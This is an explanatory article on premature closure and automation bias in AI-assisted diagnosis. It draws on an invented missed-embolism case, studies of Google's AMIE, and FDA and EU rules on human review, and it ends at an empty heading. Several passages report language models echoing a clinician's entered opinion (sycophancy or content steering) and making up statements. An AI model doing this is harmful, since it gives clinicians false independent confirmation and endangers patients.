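# Premature closure in AI-assisted diagnosis and the limits of late human review

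## How a diagnosis closes too early, and where AI enters

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis and ending the search for alternatives before the evidence warrants it. It is among the most common patterns researchers find when they analyze missed or wrong diagnoses. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) cites an estimate that diagnosis fails in roughly 10–15% of cases across medicine, with lower rates in specialties that work from images and a much higher rate in psychiatry.

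Physicians have long studied how their own first impressions mislead them, but the first impression may now come from software. An AI system may summarize a patient's complaint before any doctor reads it, propose a list of diagnoses, mark a suspicious area on a scan, or draft the note the next doctor relies on. The usual safeguard is a human check, often after someone has proposed a diagnosis and gathered most of the evidence. A check at that stage is a late review, and its effectiveness depends on what has happened to the diagnosis by then.

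### From complaint to diagnosis

In principle, diagnosis is a loop. The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and gather more information if the diagnosis does not fit. The working diagnosis may be one condition or a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the findings. When the list has shrunk to one or two, clinicians verify the leading candidate by asking whether it explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. They can treat without certainty once they have reduced doubt enough to choose well, and they use the patient's response to reassess the diagnosis.

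Physicians begin forming diagnostic hypotheses very quickly. In the 1970s, researchers watched physicians think aloud while examining actors playing patients. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early, then collected information to confirm or refute them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that students did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. Emergency physicians start even sooner. In *Insights into emergency physicians minds*, researchers interviewed 15 experts over video of their own cases, and almost all had formed hypotheses from a little information before they met the patient. In *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments*, general practitioners working in emergency departments also described making early decisions from the written triage notes alone.

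A doctor needs an early hypothesis to know what to ask. But as Croskerry and colleagues point out, clinical reasoning includes deciding what information to collect, so the early hypothesis also shapes the evidence that everyone later uses to judge it.

### One invented patient

In this invented case, a 71-year-old retired bus driver has had heart failure for four years. His heart pumps too weakly, and fluid backs up into his lungs and legs. One evening he becomes short of breath. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that formed in a leg vein, broke loose and lodged in an artery of the lung. Three weeks earlier, a surgeon at another hospital had replaced his right knee, which raises the risk of such clots. The surgeon's letter sits unread among the scanned documents in his record.

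The patient's wife tells the ambulance crew that his heart is playing up again. The crew repeats this to the triage nurse, who sorts arrivals by urgency. Triage software combines the nurse's entry with his list of past illnesses and produces one line: short of breath, known heart failure.

The emergency physician reads that line and, before she opens the curtain, suspects worsening heart failure or a chest infection. A second program generates a differential from the same line and the same list of illnesses, ranking worsening heart failure first, pneumonia second and embolism sixth. She orders a chest X-ray and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. The BNP is high, but it was also high last spring, when he felt well. Image software marks fluid at the base of both lungs and nothing else. The hospital also owns software that flags clots on CT scans, but it never runs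 because nobody has ordered a CT scan.

By ten o'clock her working diagnosis is worsening heart failure, and she gives him a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid. He passes a lot of urine and, on oxygen, feels somewhat better. A drafting program turns the conversation and the results into an admission note, and she corrects a dose and signs it. The night team takes him over as a patient with worsening heart failure. In the morning a senior physician reads the note, sees that the history, the BNP, the X-ray and the response to treatment all agree, and countersigns it. Nobody has compared his calves, and the right one is swollen and sore.

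Software could shape each of these six steps, and at each one somebody could have caught the mistake:

| Step | Possible AI output | Who could check | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | Triage summary | Triage nurse, or the physician on first reading | The surgeon's letter |
| Early hypotheses | Differential list | Emergency physician | Asking what else has happened to him this month |
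| Tests | A mark on an image, or no mark | Radiologist or emergency physician | A CT scan that nobody has ordered |
| Working diagnosis | A ranked diagnosis or suggested treatment | Emergency physician, before treating | Last spring's BNP; a look at both calves |
| Handover | Draft note | Night team | A fresh history and examination |
| Final review | Summary of the record, or a second AI opinion | Senior physician | Whatever the note left out |

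Decision support is the general term for software that offers clinicians diagnoses, risk scores, marks on images or next steps. In *Transforming clinical reasoning*, Greengrass (2026) describes systems that combine imaging, laboratory results and clinical notes into diagnostic recommendations. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022) prototyped a differential-diagnosis tool for use during triage, about as early as such a tool can be used.

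Both did so because they saw AI as a remedy for premature closure. Sibbald and colleagues note that a leading cause of error in emergency departments is failing to consider the right diagnosis, and they credit these tools with small but significant reductions in error. Greengrass argues that a person can hold only four or five items in working memory, while a machine can keep track of far more hypotheses. He also reports that OpenAI's o1, a language model since superseded, had already exceeded human baselines in generating differentials. The bus driver's list did include embolism, which a physician without the list might never have considered. But Greengrass concedes that language models can do relatively poorly on raw, uncurated patient data and produce misleading suggestions, which clinicians must then catch. The bus driver's list was generated from a record in which the most important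 item was a scan no one had read.

The order of events matters too. His physician saw the program's list before writing down her own opinion, which makes hers an AI-first workflow. In a clinician-first workflow, she would have recorded her differential before seeing the software's. If she had typed her suspicion of heart failure into a chatbot, the model might have repeated it as part of its own analysis. This effect, called content steering, can make a clinician's own opinion look like independent confirmation.

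### Five errors that overlap

The literature does not always keep the errors in this story apart, though they happen in different places and call for different remedies.

Framing is the way a case is first described, including any diagnosis the description suggests. "Short of breath, known heart failure" and "short of breath three weeks after a knee replacement" are both true of the bus driver, but they lead to different tests. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, give the example of a handover, where the way information is delivered influences how the receiving team evaluates it.

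In anchoring, the person who receives the description gives too much weight to the first piece of information and adjusts too little to what comes later. Awanzo and Thompson describe a clinician who mistakes a tear in the body's main artery for a heart attack and keeps that diagnosis despite later conflicting findings.

Premature closure means stopping the diagnostic search too early, and it can occur separately from anchoring. A physician who anchors on heart failure may still order the CT scan, and another may close too early on an idea that came late, say from a single blood result. Definitions of premature closure differ slightly. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines it as a failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis, while Croskerry and colleagues define it as a decision made without enough information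 to rule the alternatives out. The bus driver's case fits both definitions, because nobody pursued embolism, which was sixth on a list, and nobody collected the facts that would have moved it up.

*Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002), a catalogue of thirty biases in emergency medicine, distinguishes diagnostic momentum from premature closure because momentum needs more than one person. In premature closure, a physician adopts a diagnosis without adequate verification. Momentum may involve several intermediaries, including the patient. It typically starts with an opinion, not necessarily a medical one, about the source of the symptoms. As the opinion passes from a relative to a paramedic, to a nurse, to a physician, it may come to look almost certain although nobody has added evidence. Croskerry writes that a label is convenient shorthand, but whoever accepts it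 inherits someone else's thinking. He advises reviewing the evidence again whenever a patient arrives with a diagnosis attached, above all at shift changes.

The bus driver does have heart failure, but many recorded diagnoses like this are doubtful. *Diagnostic error*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, reports that when older patients' records list heart failure, dementia, Parkinson disease or chronic obstructive lung disease, the diagnosis does not meet accepted criteria in 11% to 40% of cases. Software that builds its summary from the list of past illnesses repeats those mistakes.

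Automation bias occurs when a person relies on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag anything, when other available evidence should have led elsewhere. Accepting heart failure because it tops the program's list would be the first kind. The second is easier to overlook. When an AI fails to flag disease that is present, the result is a false negative, and a reader may take the missing flag for reassurance. The missing flag on the bus driver's X-ray gave his physician almost no information about embolism, however good the software, because a plain X-ray rarely shows a clot.

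### How often closure turns up in studied errors

Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialize in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the clinicians when possible, and judged seven cases to be nobody's fault. They found 548 contributing factors in the other 93, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system factors, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause.

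Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that software can help by reminding physicians of diagnoses they already know. The bus driver's physician knows what an embolism is, but she needed something to make her think of it at nine in the evening.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, reviewers who know how a case ended tend to find the mistake obvious, which Croskerry includes in his list of thirty as hindsight bias. Second, all 100 cases were errors, so the study cannot show how often a doctor closes early and turns out to be right.

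A small simulation study suggests that doctors who settle on a diagnosis early are usually right. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017), 25 first-year doctors treated a computerised mannequin in 70 staged emergencies while actors played the other staff. Two specialists scored the sessions and found premature closure in 78.6% and anchoring in 75.7%. Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in about 85%, so most of those who closed early must have been right, which helps to explain why the habit persists. The most common error, in 90% of sessions, was to stop looking for further diagnoses, causes or complications after finding one. This is also the problem in the bus driver's case, because heart failure and embolism can occur together.

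Prakash and colleagues also report that anchoring was associated with premature closure. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one of the two questionnaire items they used to score closure asks whether the doctor anchored on a salient feature early, so some of the link is built into the measure.

### What "before the evidence warrants it" means in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the definition of premature closure more exact. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. The rule is:

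odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the disease is present, divided by its probability if the disease is absent. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of disease by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The bus driver's starting odds of an embolism, about 1 to 90, are based on a real figure. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) reports that 1.1% of the US veterans with heart failure it studied were found to have an embolism within 30 days of an emergency visit for breathlessness. All the other numbers here are illustrative.

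Suppose that a recent knee replacement together with one swollen calf occurs in 30% of such patients who have an embolism and in 2% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 15, which raises the odds of embolism from 1:90 to 15:90, or 1:6, a probability of about 14%. In people with long-standing heart failure, BNP may be high in 90% of those with an embolism and 90% of those without one, so the high BNP has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Suppose also that a CT scan shows a clot in 90% of patients who have one and, wrongly, in 3% of those who do not. A positive scan then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises the odds to 5:1 and the probability of embolism to about 83%.

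The BNP result seemed to confirm worsening heart failure but provided no evidence for or against it. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* says that a hypothesis becomes robust by surviving several highly informative challenges, and this diagnosis had not faced any.

A scan also exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye, and it takes time, so it is not worth doing below some probability. If that threshold is 2%, a physician who knows about the knee and the calf should scan, because her estimate is 14%. One who knows about neither still estimates 1%, so stopping seems sensible to her. She calculates correctly, but her closure is premature because she is missing two facts she could easily have obtained.

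The other errors distort the same calculation differently. The way the case was framed hid the operation. A physician who anchors may notice the calf but give it too little weight, treating its likelihood ratio as 1.5 instead of 15. The odds then stay at 1 to 60, and the physician doesn't order the scan. A physician with automation bias may know every fact and still divide the odds by ten because the X-ray software marked no clot.

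Diagnostic momentum leads doctors to count the same evidence several times. A doctor can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one reflects what a finding adds to those already counted. Here, the triage line, the differential list, the draft note and the handover all drew on one entry in the list of past illnesses. If a doctor starts with the correct odds of embolism, 1 to 6, and halves them each time one of these four sources mentions "heart failure", the odds fall to 1 to 96. That is about what they would have been if nobody had examined the leg.

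The triage nurse had almost no information, but the diagnosis had barely formed and a single question might have changed it. After her, a physician had a list on her screen, and the night team had a patient they could have examined again. In the morning, the senior physician had more information than anyone had had the night before, but it came as a finished account that omitted the knee and the calf. Which of these checks can still reopen the diagnosis?

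## The case for a clinician's review at the end

Regulators and AI developers mostly rely on a final check, in which a licensed clinician reads, corrects and signs what the software has produced. In the hypothetical case of the bus driver, the senior physician did this and missed the clot. The arguments for putting a clinician last are stronger than that example suggests.

### What the clinician adds

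The clinician usually has information the model lacks. AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system, built on a language model, that interviews patients by text chat and proposes diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with patients of a Boston primary care clinic. The clinic's doctors could examine the patients, hear their voices and open their medical records, but AMIE could not. Other physicians rated AMIE's management plans and the doctors' plans without knowing which was which. Their safety ratings did not differ significantly, but they judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

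Clinicians can also reject false alarms, which matters most when a disease is rare. Suppose 11 of 1,000 breathless patients with heart failure have an embolism, roughly the rate Ly and colleagues found among US veterans. If a program flags 90% of the patients who have a clot and 10% of those who do not, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 99 false ones. If the hospital scans everyone with a flag, 99 people get radiation and contrast dye needlessly. A doctor who asks about recent surgery and examines their legs could spare many of them the scan. But nothing prompts her to look for a clot in the one patient the program missed.

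Another argument for review at the end is that it keeps a physician responsible for the patient's care. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), by Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, starts from rules around the world under which "a licensed professional remains responsible and accountable" for decisions that affect a patient's safety. It compares AMIE to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who may take the history and propose a plan while a physician keeps responsibility for both. Medicine already relies on this kind of supervision, and supervising physicians aren't expected to repeat every interview.

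Having a clinician review the case at the end also saves time. In an experiment by Vedadi and colleagues, a physician's review took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text. The comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study.

### What a review consists of

Sometimes the reviewer signs a draft report. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes an example in which software uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. A clinician should then review, revise and finalize the summary.

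In the Google experiment, the physician approved a history and a plan that AMIE had prepared. AMIE asked the patient about the complaint and medical background, formed a provisional differential, and asked further questions to narrow it. A second program screened each reply and removed any diagnosis or advice meant for that patient. AMIE then wrote a note in the standard four parts: the patient's report, measurements and observations, an assessment with a differential, and a plan. It also drafted a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.

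Vedadi and colleagues call their approach asynchronous oversight because the physician need not be present during the interview. She could open the case later on a screen they call the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message. She could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The French company Alan involves doctors more closely. It assigns every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over. Vedadi and colleagues object that such systems can grow only as fast as the supply of available doctors.

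A reviewer can check the note against the transcript. In one case AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who reads the conversation can find the pain and correct that rating, but the transcript won't contain answers to questions AMIE never asked. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each scenario. This was more than either group of clinicians in the experiment covered, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them.

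### The rules that depend on the reviewer

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software partly determines whether the FDA regulates it. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must use that information to support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The software that marked the bus driver's X-ray fails the first criterion,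 so it is regulated as a device. The program that ranked his possible diagnoses might be exempt.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain whom the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the clinician. If the bus driver's differential had come with a warning that the program had not read the scanned documents, his physician might have opened the surgeon's letter.

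The FDA also considers automation bias, and expects it to increase when there is too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A list of diagnoses for a breathless man in an emergency department could plausibly be classed as time-critical or not.

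Elsewhere the FDA trusts the reviewer a good deal. One of its examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may show only one diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if the software meets the other criteria. The FDA expects the clinician to review, revise and finalize the result. But a physician who closes too early misjudges how probable the alternatives are, and seeing only one diagnosis does not help her reconsider. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians seldom look at the basis of its recommendations.

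The European Union regulates more directly. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The form must also let those people stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

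Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for focusing on providers, because this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn a hospital about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many drafts a physician must sign in an hour. For some biometric identification systems, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 does not require this for a diagnosis.

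Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date it starts to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that these products include medical devices.

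Even that date may change. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's device rules the primary framework for such products. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that medical AI would then be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, although the Commission could reinstate some of them. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the device reform in early December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

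### AMIE with a physician in charge

Vedadi and colleagues tested asynchronous oversight on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All worked by text and had to leave the diagnosis and advice to the reviewer. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether AMIE or a person had taken the history. A separate panel of physicians judged the notes before and after the reviewers' edits, and an automated rater scored diagnostic accuracy.

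| Result | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |
| Panel rated the overall result favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE with a reviewer did better than people with a reviewer. But the review did little to improve AMIE's diagnoses. In 60 cases, the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis four times and made it worse 13 times. The panel also found that in 43.3% of cases the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully the physicians read, because most of the drafts were good and even a careless reviewer would have approved most of them.

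AMIE's high scores may explain some of this. Its differential contained the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of cases, so edits had more chances to harm it than to improve it, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression toward the mean as one explanation. They also note that they had not trained the reviewers for the task, and that reviewers and judges may have had different clinics in mind, with different tests available. The physicians did consistently correct statements that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up. The early-career physicians and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were also doing unfamiliar work, so AMIE's lead over them is hard to generalize to ordinary practice. Still, the experiment produced no evidence that a physician's late review improved a good AI diagnosis.

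Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. This time AMIE's replies included possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it. The doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript and a summary that included AMIE's list of diagnoses.

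The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up about three, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one. The last correction suggests that a physician might also catch the bus driver's missing operation, but the physician who made it was following the conversation as it happened.

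Two of the 100 patients did not attend their appointments. For the other 98, three internists reviewed the medical records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Blinded physicians found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's differentials and the doctors'.

The 90% figure calls for some caution because no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. In those cases, the internists relied on the conclusions of the treating clinicians, who could have read AMIE's list first. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, perhaps because they were easier or because the list influenced the diagnosis that the researchers used to score it.

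The researchers also examined how AMIE's working differential changed during each conversation. Further questions improved the differential when it ended up right but not when it ended up wrong, which Brodeur and colleagues compare to premature closure in physicians. AMIE grew more confident in both cases, so a reviewer could not have used its confidence to pick out the histories that needed a second look.

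This study supports a review that involves more than a signature, since the clinic's doctors met the patients, by video or in person, and could ask whatever they liked. However, the study had no comparison group without AMIE, and neither AMIE study planted errors to count how many the reviewers caught, as other trials have done. The Boston results show that the arrangement is workable for patients without emergencies, but not how much protection the doctors provided. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both studies.

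### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

Physicians who must answer for a diagnosis they approve have a reason to read it carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether that reason is enough. They randomly assigned physicians to four groups in an online experiment and analyzed results from 96, with 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from a Chinese licensing examination. For each case, the physician gave an initial diagnosis, then saw the diagnosis and rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise the initial answer if the two diagnoses differed.

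One group read that the physician bore full responsibility for the outcome, and another read that physicians and AI developers shared it equally. A third group received reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, which Liu and Wu call a dynamic arrangement. The control group received no such instructions.

Physicians given full responsibility got 59.6% of cases right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those who shared responsibility equally got 49.6% right, a drop that could be due to chance. Those given the reminders got 71.7% right, a statistically significant gain. The gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was also widest with equal sharing and narrowest with the reminders. Both of these groups changed their answers more often than the control group did, so changing an answer after seeing the AI's did not guarantee a better one.

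With 24 physicians in a group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from full responsibility, and a sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for the prospect of a lawsuit. The result for the reminders is more useful to anyone designing a review, but the program skipped the reminder whenever physician and AI agreed. The bus driver's physician agreed with her software about heart failure, so she would not have seen one.

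In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein discusses his research on how jurors judge radiologists who miss an abnormality. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient suing if the radiologist had read the images once, after seeing the AI's feedback, than if the radiologist had read them first without AI and then again with it. Bernstein says the second reading takes longer but reduces legal liability. A hospital that wants to protect its reviewers in court therefore has a reason to have them form an opinion before they see the AI's result.

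His other findings complicate the argument about false alarms. People held a radiologist more liable for missing disease after contradicting an AI than for missing it with no AI involved. A radiologist who dismisses a flag therefore takes on a legal risk she would avoid by accepting it, even if most such flags are wrong. But telling people how often the AI errs made them more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it.

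### What the reviewer needs

The case for a late review assumes that the reviewer has the evidence, the time and an independent judgment.

The reviewer's evidence has to include whatever would expose the error. In interviews after the Google experiment, the reviewing physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly. They could see every word the patient had typed, but to learn anything else they had to send the case for a follow-up consultation. The bus driver's senior physician could have walked to his bed and looked at his legs. A colleague signing the note from another building would need a reason to ask someone else to look.

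Enough time for the review is harder to guarantee. In the Boston clinic, doctors completed 60 surveys after appointments, and in 16 of them they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Staff had to email the documents from a separate system, so better integration may fix part of this. But the physicians in the Google experiment had the case in front of them and still found reviewing hard work, and AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. Giving a reviewer enough time for each case also conflicts with the argument that she can handle more patients. She saves time by not repeating the interview and the examination, which were the steps most likely to reveal the bus driver's clot.

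The clinic's doctors said in interviews that AMIE had shifted their appointments from gathering information to verifying it, and most of them liked the change. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had read AMIE's material, the doctor thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. It could have reminded them of a diagnosis they would have missed, or led them away from one they would have found. The physicians who supervised the conversations praised AMIE's thoroughness but warned that clinicians might rely on it too much and anchor on its diagnoses.

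## The case for an earlier check or for separate judgments

A clinician who reads an AI's diagnosis before forming her own has trouble judging the case independently. Three main proposals try to avoid this. The clinician could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The AI could offer a broad list of possibilities before the clinician has any in mind. Or the clinician and the AI could divide the work so that they judge different things.

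### Recording a diagnosis first

Nguyen (2026), in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, imagines a trainee who sees a confusing patient and asks an AI tool for the most likely diagnoses before writing any assessment. The answer may be right, but it depends entirely on what the trainee chose to type. Nguyen wants the clinician to reason first, the AI to challenge or extend that reasoning, and the clinician to decide. Chest pain, for example, has many possible causes to consider at the start. In an analysis of more than 42 million visits to US emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. More than half had a cause outside the heart.

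The best argument for having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is that it makes disagreement visible. If a physician writes "heart failure or pneumonia" and the AI then ranks embolism first, she has to explain the difference or look into it. If she sees the AI's list first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same answer alone.

Nguyen also worries about a longer-term problem he calls never-skilling. A trainee who always starts from the AI's differential never practices making one, and may later be unable to spot errors in the AI's. Experienced doctors may lose skills too. *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor* (Doraiswamy and Benioff, 2025) describes European gastroenterologists who used AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. When they stopped using it, they found fewer precancerous polyps than they had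 before they ever used it. The essay also describes a Duke University test of software that looks for swelling and microbleeds in the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find these subtle spots but often mistook harmless blurs for them. The Duke team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and use the software as a second opinion.

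The comparison also means little if the AI has already seen the clinician's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an idea to test, recording both preliminary judgments before either side sees the other's. Most chatbots make it easy to enter the clinician's answer first instead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician's answer came first, and 3% when it came second.

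Two opinions formed separately can still share a mistake. If the bus driver's physician had written her differential before looking at the program's, both would still have started from the same triage line. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* makes this point about intensive care, where the clinician and the model usually reason from the same incomplete data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Recording a diagnosis first would have helped the bus driver only if his physician had examined him, or asked about his past month, before writing it.

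The main drawback is the extra time. Everett and colleagues found that cases took 57 seconds longer on average when the clinician went first, a difference that could be due to chance. But their clinicians were reading written cases. A radiologist who reads a scan alone and then again with AI may have to do much of the work twice. A physician in a crowded emergency department may type the first diagnosis she thinks of to unlock the AI's answer, which would record the first impression she most needs to question.

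### Offering a list before the first hypothesis

Olga Kostopoulou, a psychologist who studies how general practitioners reach diagnoses, has worked with colleagues on the opposite order, in which advice comes before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. They argue that a doctor's own first idea narrows the questions she asks. By the time she has a diagnosis to record, she has to weigh any advice against answers she collected in support of that idea.

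In *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, 2017), 90 UK family physicians conducted simulated online consultations with six patients whose symptoms only weakly suggested cancer. When physicians mentioned cancer at the outset, their odds of later diagnosing it were about five times as high, and their odds of making an appropriate referral were twice as high. They also asked more questions about cancer, which accounted for 29% of the link between first impression and diagnosis.

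Those first impressions were not assigned at random, so a doctor who thinks of cancer early may know more about cancer and would have done better anyway. To show that a suggestion from outside has the same effect, researchers have to supply one. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) did this in a randomized trial with simulated patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) then tested a prototype built into a commercial record system, with actors as patients.

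An early list can be no better than the information it is based on. The bus driver's list ranked embolism sixth because the program had no information about his knee. A physician working quickly might consider only the top three and feel that she had been thorough. A list without embolism could have done more harm than no list, because the omission might have reassured her.

The program could put embolism near the top of its list for every breathless patient with heart failure, but nearly all of those warnings would be false alarms. So it matters whether the program presents embolism as a reason to order a scan or to ask about recent surgery, which takes a minute.

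An early AI check and a separate physician judgment could be combined, because they happen at different times and involve different kinds of AI output. A triage nurse could see a broad, unranked list of possible diagnoses before anyone takes a history. The physician could then examine the patient and record a diagnosis before seeing which one the AI favors. This would add two steps to every case and would still depend on the quality of the list.

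### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol would often stop asking a radiologist and an AI to do the same job. They call this role separation, and set it out in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the journal's publisher, describes three versions:

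- The AI does the first part of the work, such as assembling the patient's history from the record, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- Cases go to different readers according to how complex and clear they are. The AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

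A hospital could switch between these versions. Rajpurkar and Topol give the example of a trauma center that has AI read chest X-rays first overnight and has doctors read them first when it is teaching residents.

Rajpurkar and Topol argue that when radiologists share a task with AI, they sometimes defer to it when it is wrong and sometimes dismiss it when it is right. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. If each has a separate job, the radiologist doesn't have to make that judgment on every image. He and Topol also ask for pilot programs that measure accuracy and patient outcomes, and for a body that would certify AI systems for clinical work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* identifies Rajpurkar as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the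 subject.

The versions carry different risks. When AI assembles the history, a radiologist still reads every image, but the AI frames the case. If it had summarized the bus driver's record without opening the surgeon's letter, no one else would have been responsible for finding the letter. When AI clears normal X-rays on its own, the patient gets no second look, and a false negative goes straight into the record.

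Rajpurkar has since proposed a more detailed rule for sorting cases, reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. This partly resembles Nguyen's proposal, because a clinician has to form an opinion before she can know she is unsure of it.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

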